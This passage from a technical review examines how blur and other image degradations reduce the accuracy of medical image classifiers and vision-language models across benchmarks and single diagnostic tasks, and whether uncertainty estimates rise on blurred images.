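Other details depend on the implementation. YAMLE draws the direction of motion at random, so two runs can produce different test images. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds slight compression damage on top of the defect being tested. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by testing on the same published images, which both ImageNet-C and MedMNIST-C provide.

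### MedMNIST-C

MedMNIST-C consists of degraded versions of the test images in MedMNIST+, a public set of 12 medical collections. The images are 224 × 224 pixels and cover nine imaging types. Every collection includes JPEG compression and pixelation, which imitates the enlargement of a low-resolution image. The kind of blur varies:

| Images | Collections | Blur applied |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology slides | PathMNIST | Defocus, motion |
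| Blood cells | BloodMNIST | Defocus, motion |
| Chest X-rays | ChestMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST | Gaussian |
| Abdominal CT | OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST, OrganSMNIST | Gaussian |
| Skin lesions | DermaMNIST | Defocus, motion, zoom |
| Retinal photographs | RetinaMNIST | Defocus, motion |
| Tissue microscopy | TissueMNIST | Gaussian |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections made with light) | OCTMNIST | Defocus, motion |
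| Breast ultrasound | BreastMNIST | Motion |

Gaussian blur thus appears in only six of the 12 collections. (The paper mentions it as a frequent fault of retinal photographs too, but its list of applied defects has defocus and motion there.)

Di Salvo and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and one vision transformer, ViT-B, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how to combine information from them. They took versions of all five pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on the clean images of each collection, and averaged the results of three runs.

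They scored the networks by balanced error. If E(s) is a network's balanced error at severity s for one defect, and A(s) is AlexNet's, the network's score for that defect is

BE = 100 × Σ E(s) / Σ A(s)

with both sums running over the five levels. A score below 100 means fewer errors than AlexNet. The purpose of dividing by AlexNet's errors is to put easy and hard defects on a common scale. The relative score first subtracts the errors on clean images:

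rBE = 100 × Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s) − A(clean)]

Suppose a network has a balanced error of 0.10 on clean images and 0.12, 0.16, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.40 at the five levels of degradation. AlexNet has 0.20 on clean images and 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.47 at the same levels. The errors over the five levels sum to 1.20 for the network and 1.60 for AlexNet, so BE is 75. Subtracting each model's clean error at every level leaves 0.70 and 0.60, so rBE is 117. The network has a lower error than AlexNet on degraded images, but degradation raises its error more.

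Averaged over all 12 collections, the results were:

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, degraded | BE | rBE | BE, blur only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 | 166.1 | 123 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 | 148.4 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 114.0 | 91 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 | 59.9 | 77 |

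The networks differed by only about 5 points on clean images but by nearly 16 on degraded ones. ViT-B lost 6.9 points on average, while DenseNet121, which was more accurate than ViT-B on clean images, lost 20.4.

The blur scores include errors that the networks also make on clean images. ResNet50's balanced error on clean images was 15% higher than AlexNet's (24.6% against 21.3%), so much of its blur score of 123 may not be due to blur. VGG16's score of 91 is about the same as the ratio of its clean error to AlexNet's. The evidence of better resistance to blur is stronger for ViT-B, because its clean error was almost equal to AlexNet's and its blur score was 77.

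Comparing blur scores with scores for other defects also doesn't show which defect is more harmful. ResNet50 fell further behind AlexNet on compression and pixelation (a score of 177) than on blur (123), but blur might still have caused more errors in both networks.

The ranking of the networks in MedMNIST-C partly contradicts ImageNet-C, where ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on degraded photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter, as some of their training sets contain fewer than 1,000 images. The training method, which they kept the same for all networks, may also matter, as it did in the shuffling experiment by Burgert and colleagues.

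### Why the averages do not match

Published BE values can't be reproduced from the average accuracies, because Di Salvo and colleagues calculated a ratio for each defect and then averaged the ratios. For example, ResNet50's average balanced error on degraded images was 43.8% and AlexNet's was 37.1%. The ratio of those averages is 118%, but ResNet50's published BE is 131.5%.

Averaging the ratios gives great weight to defects that barely affect AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet loses 1 point from compression and 20 from blur, while another network loses 3 and 18. Both lose 21 points in total, but the second network's relative scores are 300 for compression and 90 for blur. Their average is 195, which makes the second network look almost twice as fragile as AlexNet.

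This affects what readers can conclude about particular networks. Based on rBE, Di Salvo and colleagues describe VGG16's drop as severe and ResNet50 as the least robust network. But in percentage points, VGG16 lost slightly less than AlexNet (14.6 against 15.8), and DenseNet121 lost slightly more than ResNet50 (20.4 against 19.2). ViT-B ranks first under degradation by either measure, but the order of the other four is much less certain.

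Both kinds of average are valid, but the most destructive defects dominate the ratio of averages, while trivial ones can dominate the average of ratios. Readers could check both if papers published the accuracy for each defect and severity.

### Later benchmarks

All five networks in MedMNIST-C predate it by several years. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested a newer kind, the vision-language model, which learns from pairs of images and text. It can classify an image by choosing the written description that fits it best, often without further training on the task.

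They also built another benchmark, MediMeta-C, because they considered the images in MedMNIST-C too low in resolution and objected to its separate defect lists. It applies the same seven defects at five levels of severity to five collections, which makes 175 degraded test sets. The defects include motion blur and zoom blur but not Gaussian blur. A common list makes comparison easier, but some defects are hard to justify physically for some imaging types. Zoom blur, for example, imitates a camera moving towards its subject, which does not happen in a chest X-ray.

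Imam and colleagues used CLIP, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, as the baseline instead of AlexNet, so their scores are not comparable with those in MedMNIST-C. They conclude that existing medical models degrade severely, but several of the models did so poorly on clean images that they had little performance to lose. On clean images of eight types of blood cell, CLIP was right 17.8% of the time and BioMedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical text and images, 8.6%. Guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

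A model that does not work can even look robust. On breast ultrasound images, UniMedCLIP classified 114 of the 156 test images correctly (73.08%), both when they were clean and under each of the seven defects, as one would expect if it gave every image the same answer. It had the best robustness score of the five models in that test. Its balanced error would presumably have been 0.5, which would have exposed the problem.

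Imam and colleagues also adapted BioMedCLIP by training a small part of it on up to 10% of the clean training images. The resulting model, RobustMedCLIP, was 80% accurate on clean blood cell images in MediMeta-C, but its accuracy fell to 64% with zoom blur and 44% with motion blur. On MedMNIST images of the same kinds of cell, motion blur reduced accuracy only from 70% to 62%, a loss of 8 points rather than 36. The paper's version of MedMNIST-C seems to differ from Di Salvo and colleagues' original, because it reports results for noise and zoom blur on the blood cells, and the original list for that collection includes neither.

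On the OCT images from MedMNIST, RobustMedCLIP's accuracy rose from 46.5% to 64.9% under motion blur. The model probably suited the clean images badly, since blur is unlikely to have made the diagnosis so much clearer. If so, its clean accuracy is a poor baseline.

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four much smaller networks, each with fewer than a million trainable weights, on 50 images per class from seven MedMNIST collections. One of them, ZACH-ViT, is a transformer that receives no information about each patch's position in the image. They tested the networks under Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out areas, each at three severity levels.

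Of the four models, ZACH-ViT had the best average rank across the collections, at 1.57 on both clean and degraded images. On degraded images, TransMIL, another transformer, averaged 2.00, followed by ABMIL at 3.14 and Minimal-ViT at 3.29.

The models rank differently by the share of their clean score that they kept. ABMIL kept 96% and ZACH-ViT 92%. Calculated from the published scores, Minimal-ViT kept about 94% and TransMIL about 91%, so the two weakest models kept the most. On pathology slides, ABMIL kept 98% of its clean F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct), but that score was only 0.257. TransMIL kept 96% of 0.523, so its score after degradation was still about twice as high as ABMIL's. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero therefore warn against judging robustness by a single number.

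These later studies extend degraded testing to new kinds of model, but they do not establish which design is most robust to blur. ViT-B's advantage comes from one study of large pre-trained networks, and the 2026 test included no large or pre-trained networks. Many of the differences between the best models in the 2026 test were also small, and the study did no formal significance tests.

### What an average over defects hides

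An average over defects may not show how well a network handles blur. In MedMNIST-C, Gaussian blur is one of 13 defects for chest X-rays and CT, counting increases and decreases in brightness or contrast separately. Defocus and motion blur are two of the six defects for OCT. A network could perform terribly on blurred chest X-rays and still have a good average. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that their averages do not isolate the source of each difference. They plot results for individual defects in selected cases, but their main scores combine all five defects.

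A single average can cover very different results across types of degradation or image collections. RobustMedCLIP's average of 43% on degraded blood cells in MediMeta-C includes 68% under brightness changes and 19% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. ResNet18, a smaller network, had an average AUC of 0.84 on the degraded images of MedMNIST-C, but this ranged from 0.66 on ChestMNIST to 0.98 on blood cells. The paper does not list the clean AUCs beside these figures, so readers can't tell how much of the range comes from degradation and how much from the difficulty of the task.

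Averaging over severity levels conceals the shape of the decline. The following two invented networks have the same average accuracy over the five levels, 70.4%:

| Network | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 84% | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 90% | 76% | 74% | 71% | 67% | 64% |

Whether network A or network B is better depends on how often each level of blur occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over defects weighted by their real-world frequency, but the benchmark score weights every defect and level equally. In a clinic where 80% of images were sharp, 12% were at level 1, 5% at level 2, 2% at level 3 and 1% at level 4, network A would be 88.9% accurate and network B 86.9%. Network B would be the better choice where severe blur was common. Both figures are far above the benchmark average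 because most of this clinic's images are sharp.

Balanced error also doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms. If blur reduces one network to 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and another to 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, both have a balanced error of 0.30. The first misses half of the patients with the disease, while the second flags half of the healthy ones for further tests.

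## Accuracy as blur increases in single diagnostic tasks

Studies of a single diagnosis often report details that benchmark averages omit, such as the score at each blur level and the kinds of error the model makes. The most complete figures are for the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Some scaphoid fractures are too fine for doctors to see on an X-ray.

### Scaphoid fractures

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested EfficientNetB1, a convolutional network, on 640 wrist X-rays from a hospital system in Taiwan, after developing it on more than 14,000 others. They cropped each test X-ray to the scaphoid, resized the crop to 240 × 240 pixels and then blurred it, so σ describes the blur in the image that the network receives.

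The error counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision (the share of fracture calls that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

| σ (pixels) | PSNR | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 dB | 90.3% | 29 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 42.7 dB | 84.2% | 27 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 dB | 80.8% | 22 | 101 |
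| 2.0 | 37.2 dB | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| 2.5 | 35.5 dB | 72.5% | 41 | 135 |
| 3.0 | 34.8 dB | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |

Accuracy fell fastest between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, by 6 points, and hardly changed after σ = 2.5. For comparison, a program that called every X-ray normal would be 54% accurate.

With blur up to σ = 2, the network raised five times as many false alarms but missed almost no additional fractures, even though blur makes a thin fracture line fainter. The network may have learned to treat some fine detail, such as the crisp grain of healthy bone, as a sign that the bone was intact. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they saw the same effect when they removed fine detail by shrinking the whole X-ray to 400 pixels wide before cropping it. The network then missed 25 fractures and raised 155 false alarms.

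### Comparing blur with other defects at equal PSNR

Lin and colleagues compared defects at similar PSNR so that blur would not look more harmful just because they had applied more of it. They estimated by regression that, between 35 and 50 dB, accuracy was 5 to 12% lower under blur than under the other changes that did not alter the image's geometry. For example, accuracy was 76.3% under blur at σ = 2 (37.2 dB), 86.1% under JPEG compression (36.7 dB) and 84.2% under grey noise (36.1 dB).

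This makes it unlikely that blur did more harm only because it changed the pixels more. But PSNR measures only the size of the changes, not where they occur. Blur alters edges, where a fracture would show, much more than smooth areas.

Other results from the same study show that PSNR can be a poor guide to accuracy. Lin and colleagues resized whole X-rays, most of them originally 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide, to a width of 1,400 and then cropped them. The PSNR was 34.5 dB, about the same as for blur of σ = 3, but accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 72.0% for the blurred images. Small shifts in the crop's position may explain the low PSNR, since PSNR compares images pixel by pixel. A mild contrast filter lowered PSNR to 27.6 dB, far below that of any blurred set, but the network was still 88.8% accurate.

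Lin and colleagues also pooled 18,560 degraded images, sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM, and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with average quality. But each group mixed several defects, so this trend can't predict the effect of blur alone.

They call the network surprisingly resilient to JPEG compression. Its accuracy was 91.4% at the lightest compression and 86.1% at a strength of 70 on their scale. At the strongest setting, 90, they report an accuracy of over 81% in the text but 76.6% in the results table. The table is probably right, because its precision and recall imply the same figure.

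Accuracy also understates the harm from the compression. At strengths 50 and 70 the network missed 54 fractures, more than under the strongest blur. The contrast filter, which can help human readers, skewed the errors even further toward missed fractures. At its strongest setting the network missed 136 of the 295 fractures and raised only 11 false alarms. The network's accuracy was 77.0%, almost the same as under blur of σ = 2, where it missed 27 fractures.

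Some of the tests simulated the screenshots that doctors often send when they can't access the original file. Accuracy was 86.3% on screenshots of 900 × 1,050 pixels, but 82.8% and 78.1% on two sets of smaller ones. Most of the extra errors were again false alarms. Lin and colleagues suggest zooming in on the scaphoid before taking the screenshot.

### Prostate cancer on pathology slides

In an earlier test on prostate tissue, blur mainly caused the classifier to miss cancer. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) tested a convolutional network that sorts patches of a slide, each 300 pixels (about 150 micrometres) wide, into tumour, benign gland and other tissue. They drew 120,000 patches from each of six sets of slides and blurred them at 16 levels, widening the blur kernel by 2 pixels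 at each level.

At the first two levels of blur, the network missed 372 (0.7%) and 2,476 (5%) of 50,000 tumour patches. Pathologists still found the focus tolerable at both levels. Accuracy kept falling at later levels.

The exact strength of these blurs is uncertain. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues give the first two kernel sizes as 1 and 3 pixels, but a one-pixel kernel leaves an image unchanged, so the first level must have been produced some other way. If the second level used OpenCV's default for a 3-pixel kernel, σ was 0.8. That would leave 88% of the contrast in stripes 10 pixels apart and 45% in stripes 4 pixels apart.

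The test used only patches that the network had classified correctly before blurring, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. This exaggerates the net loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, blur made 60 right answers wrong and corrected 10 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 5 points. A test on only the 900 images that the network had classified correctly before blurring would show a loss of 6.7 points.

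A pathologist examined the errors at the fourth level. Many of the missed patches contained a single tumour gland or less, and others came from tumours whose glands closely resemble normal ones. The false alarms tended to be benign patches that already looked slightly like cancer, for instance from inflammation or precancerous changes. In an example patch, a heat map of the areas that influenced the decision stayed much the same after the answer changed from tumour to benign. The network was apparently still using the right area but could no longer detect the features it needed there.

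Most cancers fill many patches, so missing 5% of tumour patches does not mean missing 5% of patients. A very small tumour is more likely to be missed because it may consist entirely of the kind of patch that the program misclassifies first. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues consider missed tumour worse than a false alarm because a pathologist will normally review the areas that the program highlights and would notice a false alarm there. The pathologist has no prompt to check an area that the program has passed as benign.

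One of the six sets came from the network's own training images, and accuracy on it stayed higher under every artefact. A test that reuses training images would therefore overestimate robustness. Compression did less harm here too: the F1 score stayed above 0.95 until the JPEG quality setting fell below 15, then dropped suddenly.

### A pathology model that collapsed on one task

*Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports a much steeper fall in accuracy for PathCLIP, a vision-language model trained on more than 200,000 pairs of pathology images and text. The model matched images to written descriptions without training on either of the two tasks.

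| Blur setting | Accuracy, lung tissue | Accuracy, bone tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 59.5% |

At the strongest blur, PathCLIP's accuracy on the lung set was 21.8%, the same as the share of normal patches in the set (1,832 normal and 6,574 tumour), so the model seems to have classified every patch as normal, including all the tumours. The published F1 score of 0.078 is consistent with this if it is an average of the two classes' scores, weighted by class size.

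Yet the blurred lung images still contained much of the evidence needed to classify them. Zheng and colleagues also used PathCLIP to find the images most similar to each patch. At the strongest blur, the five closest matches all belonged to the patch's own class in 74% of cases, compared with 95% without blur. Five images picked at random would all match about 23% of the time. Most of the collapse in accuracy therefore looks like distribution shift, because the part of the model that processes images could still largely separate tumour from normal tissue, but its output no longer matched the right written description.

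Accuracy fell less on the bone images, and some of that loss may not be due to blur. The mildest blur lowered accuracy by 6 points to about 63%, but so did mild changes in brightness, contrast, saturation or resolution. A processing step common to all the altered images might explain the drop. On the lung patches, the same mild changes left accuracy at 71 to 77%, so perhaps half of the initial 40-point drop there was specific to blur.

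Image size could explain why the bone images withstood stronger blur. They were originally 1,024 pixels wide, and the model takes images 224 pixels wide. If the software blurred them before shrinking them, a σ of 4 pixels would have shrunk to less than 1 pixel.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that PathCLIP is relatively robust, but warn that blur and low resolution can seriously reduce its performance. "Relatively robust" is hard to defend for the lung images, where even the mildest blur lowered accuracy by 40 points.

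### Retinal photographs and images of the cervix

In *Understanding How Fundus Image Quality Degradation Affects CNN-based Diagnosis*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used several convolutional networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease caused by diabetes, from retinal photographs. Here too, blur reduced performance significantly, whereas disturbed lighting and artefacts on the retina had relatively slight effects. This ranking depends on how strongly they applied each defect, because there is no natural way to match an amount of uneven lighting to blur of a given σ.

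*НАДЕЖНЫЙ ИИ ДЛЯ СЕТЧАТКИ* (2025), whose title means "Reliable AI for the retina", reports that a ResNet-50 trained on 35,000 photographs had an AUC of 0.904 for detecting retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. Blur of σ = 5 pixels lowered the AUC by 0.062, and a 75% loss of resolution by 0.074. The blur therefore raised the chance of ranking a healthy eye above a diseased one from about 10% to 16%. The paper appeared in a minor journal, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

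Blur also worsened the performance of a network that classifies photographs of the cervix. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Network Visualization and Pyramidal Feature Comparison for Ablative Treatability Classification*, trained the network to predict whether a doctor can treat precancerous tissue by destroying it with heat. They used 1,033 photographs that experts considered clear-cut cases (729 treatable, 304 not) and kept about a fifth for testing. They resized each photograph to 1,200 pixels along its longer side before classification.

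Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.47% on the original photographs, 67.15% after Gaussian blur with a kernel size of 19, and 36.32% with a kernel size of 49. They give the largest loss as 50.15%, which is the difference in percentage points and amounts to 58% of the original accuracy. They do not state σ, but OpenCV's default would make it 3.2 pixels for the smaller kernel and 7.7 pixels for the larger.

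Labelling every cervix treatable would be correct about 71% of the time, which is better than the network did even at the lighter blur. At the stronger blur, if the test set had the same mix of treatable and untreatable cases as the whole collection, the network must have labelled at least 48% of the treatable cases untreatable, even if it got every untreatable case wrong. In a clinic, these women would be sent for further examination instead of receiving a treatment that suited them.

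Blur also changed the heat maps of example images. On the original photograph, the network relied on the area around the opening of the cervix, where doctors also look. Under the lighter blur, the highlighted area moved away from the opening, and under the stronger blur, it spread over almost the whole photograph.

### Where blur did little harm

Blur has much less effect in some tests. In *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features*, a program that locates lesions in breast ultrasound lost at most 1.47% of its mean average precision, a score for finding lesions and placing them correctly. The largest loss occurred with a 7-pixel blur kernel (σ = 1.4 by OpenCV's default). Finding a lesion depends less on fine detail than deciding whether it is malignant, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

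Chest X-ray classifiers can also tolerate some loss of detail. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) reports no significant change when the input width was reduced from 224 to 197 pixels, but a significant change when it was reduced further to 139. The experiment tested smaller images, not blurred ones, though shrinking and blurring both remove the finest patterns first.

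A small loss of accuracy under blur can also mean that the model never used fine detail. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) examines large pre-trained models that, with their weights fixed, turn each X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. Among other changes, the experiment blurs only a square of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels in the X-ray. If the embedding discards such small features, as the title states, a classifier built on it could look robust to blur but still be poor at finding small lesions.

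### What lesion size explains

The accuracy curves have different shapes. Scaphoid accuracy falls fastest between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Lung accuracy falls steeply from the start and levels off after setting 2, when PathCLIP already classifies nearly every image as normal and its accuracy can't fall much further. The cervix study tested only two blur strengths, too few to show where the slope changes.

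*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* doubles σ at each step, from 0.1 to 1.6 pixels, so more of the measurements are at light blur. Evenly spaced values can miss the point where accuracy starts to fall.

Because the images differ in size, it is fairer to compare σ as a share of image width. For the cervix figures below, we assume OpenCV's default σ. For the lung figures, we assume that the settings are values of σ on the 224-pixel input.

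| Task | σ as share of image width | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scaphoid fracture | 0.4% | 8 points |
| Scaphoid fracture | 1.25% | 20 points |
| Cervix treatability | 0.3% | 19 points |
| Cervix treatability | 0.6% | 50 points |
| Lung tumour tissue | 0.4% | 40 points |
| Lung tumour tissue | 0.9% | 67 points |

Blur affected the results for hairline fractures less than those for the cervix. The lesion-contrast calculation predicts the opposite, since the relevant structures fill much of a cervix photograph. Training may explain more of the difference than lesion size does. The scaphoid network was trained on more than 14,000 X-rays, the cervix network on about 800 photographs labelled for treatability, and PathCLIP on no examples of its task. But the three networks also differ in design, so this is only a guess.

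Lesion size seems to matter within a single task. The prostate network tended to miss patches with very little tumour, and in the mammogram experiment by Makino and colleagues, blur affected detection of tiny calcium deposits more than detection of larger lesions.

### Missed disease or false alarms

Blur caused the scaphoid and cervix networks to produce more false positives, while the prostate network and PathCLIP missed more disease. Lesion size would not predict this difference.

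The direction can even differ between two networks on the same images. In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) added noise, not blur, to breast ultrasound scans. On clean images, the pre-trained network Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and a small custom network 72%. At the highest noise level, Inception V3 lost about 32 percentage points under one type of noise, and the custom network lost about 26 under another.

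As the noise increased, Inception V3 classified more cancers as benign. The custom network sometimes detected more cancers, but only because it classified more lesions as malignant, including benign ones. The accuracy figures may be too high because the researchers used drawings of the lesion outlines as extra images and did not keep each drawing in the same data split as its scan.

Blur can shift a network's errors toward missed cases or toward false alarms, even when the network still ranks patients almost as well as before. Suppose a network flags every patient whose raw score is above 0. The scores of diseased patients form a bell curve around +1.3 and those of healthy patients a bell curve around −1.3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Blur then lowers the averages to +0.2 and −2.2.

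| Images | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 0.967 | 90% | 90% |
| Blurred | 0 | 0.955 | 58% | 99% |
| Blurred | −1 | 0.955 | 88% | 88% |
| Sharp | −1 | 0.967 | 99% | 62% |

Blur lowers the AUC by about 0.01 but raises the share of diseased patients the network misses from 10% to 42%. Lowering the threshold to −1 reverses most of that increase on blurred images. But if the clinic used the lower threshold for every image, it would flag 38% of healthy patients with sharp images.

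Unlike the scaphoid results, PathCLIP's lung results resemble this example, because the model still separated the two classes fairly well when it had stopped reporting any tumours. If the scaphoid scores also formed two bell curves of equal width, the published error rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.98 without blur, 0.93 at σ = 1 and 0.82 at σ = 3. Changing the threshold at σ = 3 would then raise the average of sensitivity and specificity from 73% to about 74% at most.

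## Whether the model's uncertainty rises with blur

A clinic could still use a classifier that loses accuracy under blur if its uncertainty were high on the images it got wrong. The software could then refer the uncertain cases to a specialist and diagnose the rest automatically. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for retinal photographs. It accepts a diagnosis if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise sends the photograph to an expert.

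A network's uncertainty could flag unreliable predictions without anyone having to define or measure blur, but only if it rises as images get worse and rises most on the images the network misclassifies.

### How to compute uncertainty

The entropy of the softmax probabilities is the uncertainty measure that takes the least computation, because it needs only one run of the network. With two classes, entropy is 1 bit at a disease probability of 0.5 and 0.29 bits at 0.05 or 0.95. But these probabilities come from a single set of weights, and other weights that fit the training images equally well might give different ones.

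Monte Carlo dropout estimates how much a model's output depends on its weights. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image many times, each time with different units switched off. The average of the results is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

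Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied this method to retinal photographs. The network gave one eye a disease probability of 1.0 in every run, so the uncertainty was 0. It classified a healthy eye correctly but with less certainty, with an average probability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Another healthy eye averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

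An ensemble replaces the repeated runs with several networks that start training from different random weights. It takes more computing because developers have to train every network.

A network can also have an extra output that estimates its uncertainty, usually as the variance of a bell curve around its prediction. Training then rewards a large variance where the prediction is wrong and a small one where it is right.

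With repeated runs or an ensemble, researchers can separate uncertainty that comes from the image from uncertainty that comes from the model. Band and colleagues use this formula:

H(average p) = average H(p) + model uncertainty

Here p stands for the probabilities from one run or one member of the ensemble, and H is entropy. The average of H(p) is the image (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which is high when each member is unsure by itself. The remainder is the model (or epistemic) uncertainty, which is high when the members disagree. For an ensemble of two networks:

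| Disease probabilities | Total uncertainty | From the image | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

If blur destroys evidence, each network should become less confident, which would raise the image uncertainty. The networks' predictions may also start to differ if blur makes the image unfamiliar, which would raise the model uncertainty. But neither has to happen: in the last row, both networks predict that the patient is probably healthy, so the total uncertainty stays low even if the patient is ill.

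On ordinary test images, Monte Carlo dropout helps to find errors. Leibig and colleagues tested a network on 53,576 retinal photographs from a public Kaggle competition. Its AUC for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy was 0.927 on all the photographs, and rose to 0.938, 0.947 and 0.956 when they removed the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30%. Softmax entropy from a single run was less useful. For detecting mild or worse disease, removing up to about 30% of the photographs by this measure gave a lower AUC than removing the same number at random.

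These gains may have little to do with image quality. The photographs with the most uncertain predictions came mainly from patients close to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". Leibig and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 10% of the Kaggle photographs were too poor to grade by UK standards, but they say it is unclear how much these overlap with the photographs that had uncertain predictions.

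### Why blur can cause confident errors

If blur erases a lesion, the image looks healthy. The network might then miss the disease with high confidence, giving it a probability of 0.05, which corresponds to an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

Blur may not change entropy. In the earlier example of a network that detects a bright spot, blur lowers every diseased patient's probability from 0.88 to 0.12, the same as for healthy patients. Entropy is 0.53 bits at both values, because it depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5.

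Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can make a low-entropy prediction on a useless image. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and blur has destroyed all the evidence of it. The correct probability for each patient is then 0.05, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. A clinic that referred only patients whose predictions had entropy above 0.5 bits would refer nobody and miss every case. Entropy is low here because the disease is rare, so it doesn't measure how much information the image contains.

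Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout help only if their members' predictions differ. If the members have all learned to treat the absence of a visible lesion as a sign of health, they will probably all classify a blurred image of an eye as healthy.

A network's uncertainty may not rise enough even on images very different from those it was trained on. Leibig and colleagues ran their networks on 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. Average uncertainty was higher than on the Kaggle retinal photographs, but the ranges overlapped too much for uncertainty to reliably separate the two sets. A second program, trained to reconstruct the internal features of the training images, separated them better by measuring how poorly it reconstructed each image's features. Developers may therefore need one measure for unfamiliar images and another for difficult diagnoses.

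### DR|GRADUATE and its blur test

*DR|GRADUATE* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2019) is one of the earlier papers to test whether uncertainty increases with blur. Its network grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage) and estimates the variance of its predictions.

The network first produces a 20 × 20 map of the retina, in which each value is the grade of the worst lesion it detects in that area. The highest value on the map becomes the estimated grade m, which need not be a whole number. A separate output gives the variance v. The network then calculates a probability for each grade c from a bell curve around m:

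p(c) = exp(−(c − m)² / 2v) / Σ_k exp(−(k − m)² / 2v)

A small v puts nearly all the probability on the grade closest to m, while a large v spreads it over several grades. The training procedure minimises

loss = −α · log p(true grade) + (1 − α) · v

with α set to 0.7. The first term penalises a low probability for the true grade. The second penalises a large variance, since the network could otherwise avoid heavy penalties by always being unsure. With natural logarithms and a true grade of 2, the loss is:

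| Estimated grade m | Loss if v = 0.25 | Loss if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 0 (lesions missed) | 5.76 | 2.09 |

Predicting a larger variance raises the network's loss slightly when its prediction is right, but lowers it much more when the prediction is badly wrong. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of images on which it often made errors in training.

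How the model's uncertainty responds to blur depends on its training images. Araújo and colleagues trained DR|GRADUATE on about 35,000 Kaggle photographs, some of them out of focus, so the network could learn that blurred photographs often lead to errors. A network trained only on sharp photographs could not have learned this, and its variance might not respond to blur in the same way.

Araújo and colleagues blurred photographs from five collections with Gaussian filters of increasing σ and recorded the network's average uncertainty. The network's input was 640 × 640 pixels. They report that uncertainty tended to increase with σ. But they measured only uncertainty in this test, so it does not show whether uncertainty rose more on the photographs that the network graded wrongly.

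They also lowered the contrast of the photographs and found no relation between contrast and uncertainty. They suggest that the network was robust to these changes because it had been trained on images with randomly varied brightness and contrast. This is plausible, but constant uncertainty could also mean that the network was making more errors without becoming less sure. Measuring accuracy at each contrast level would distinguish the two explanations.

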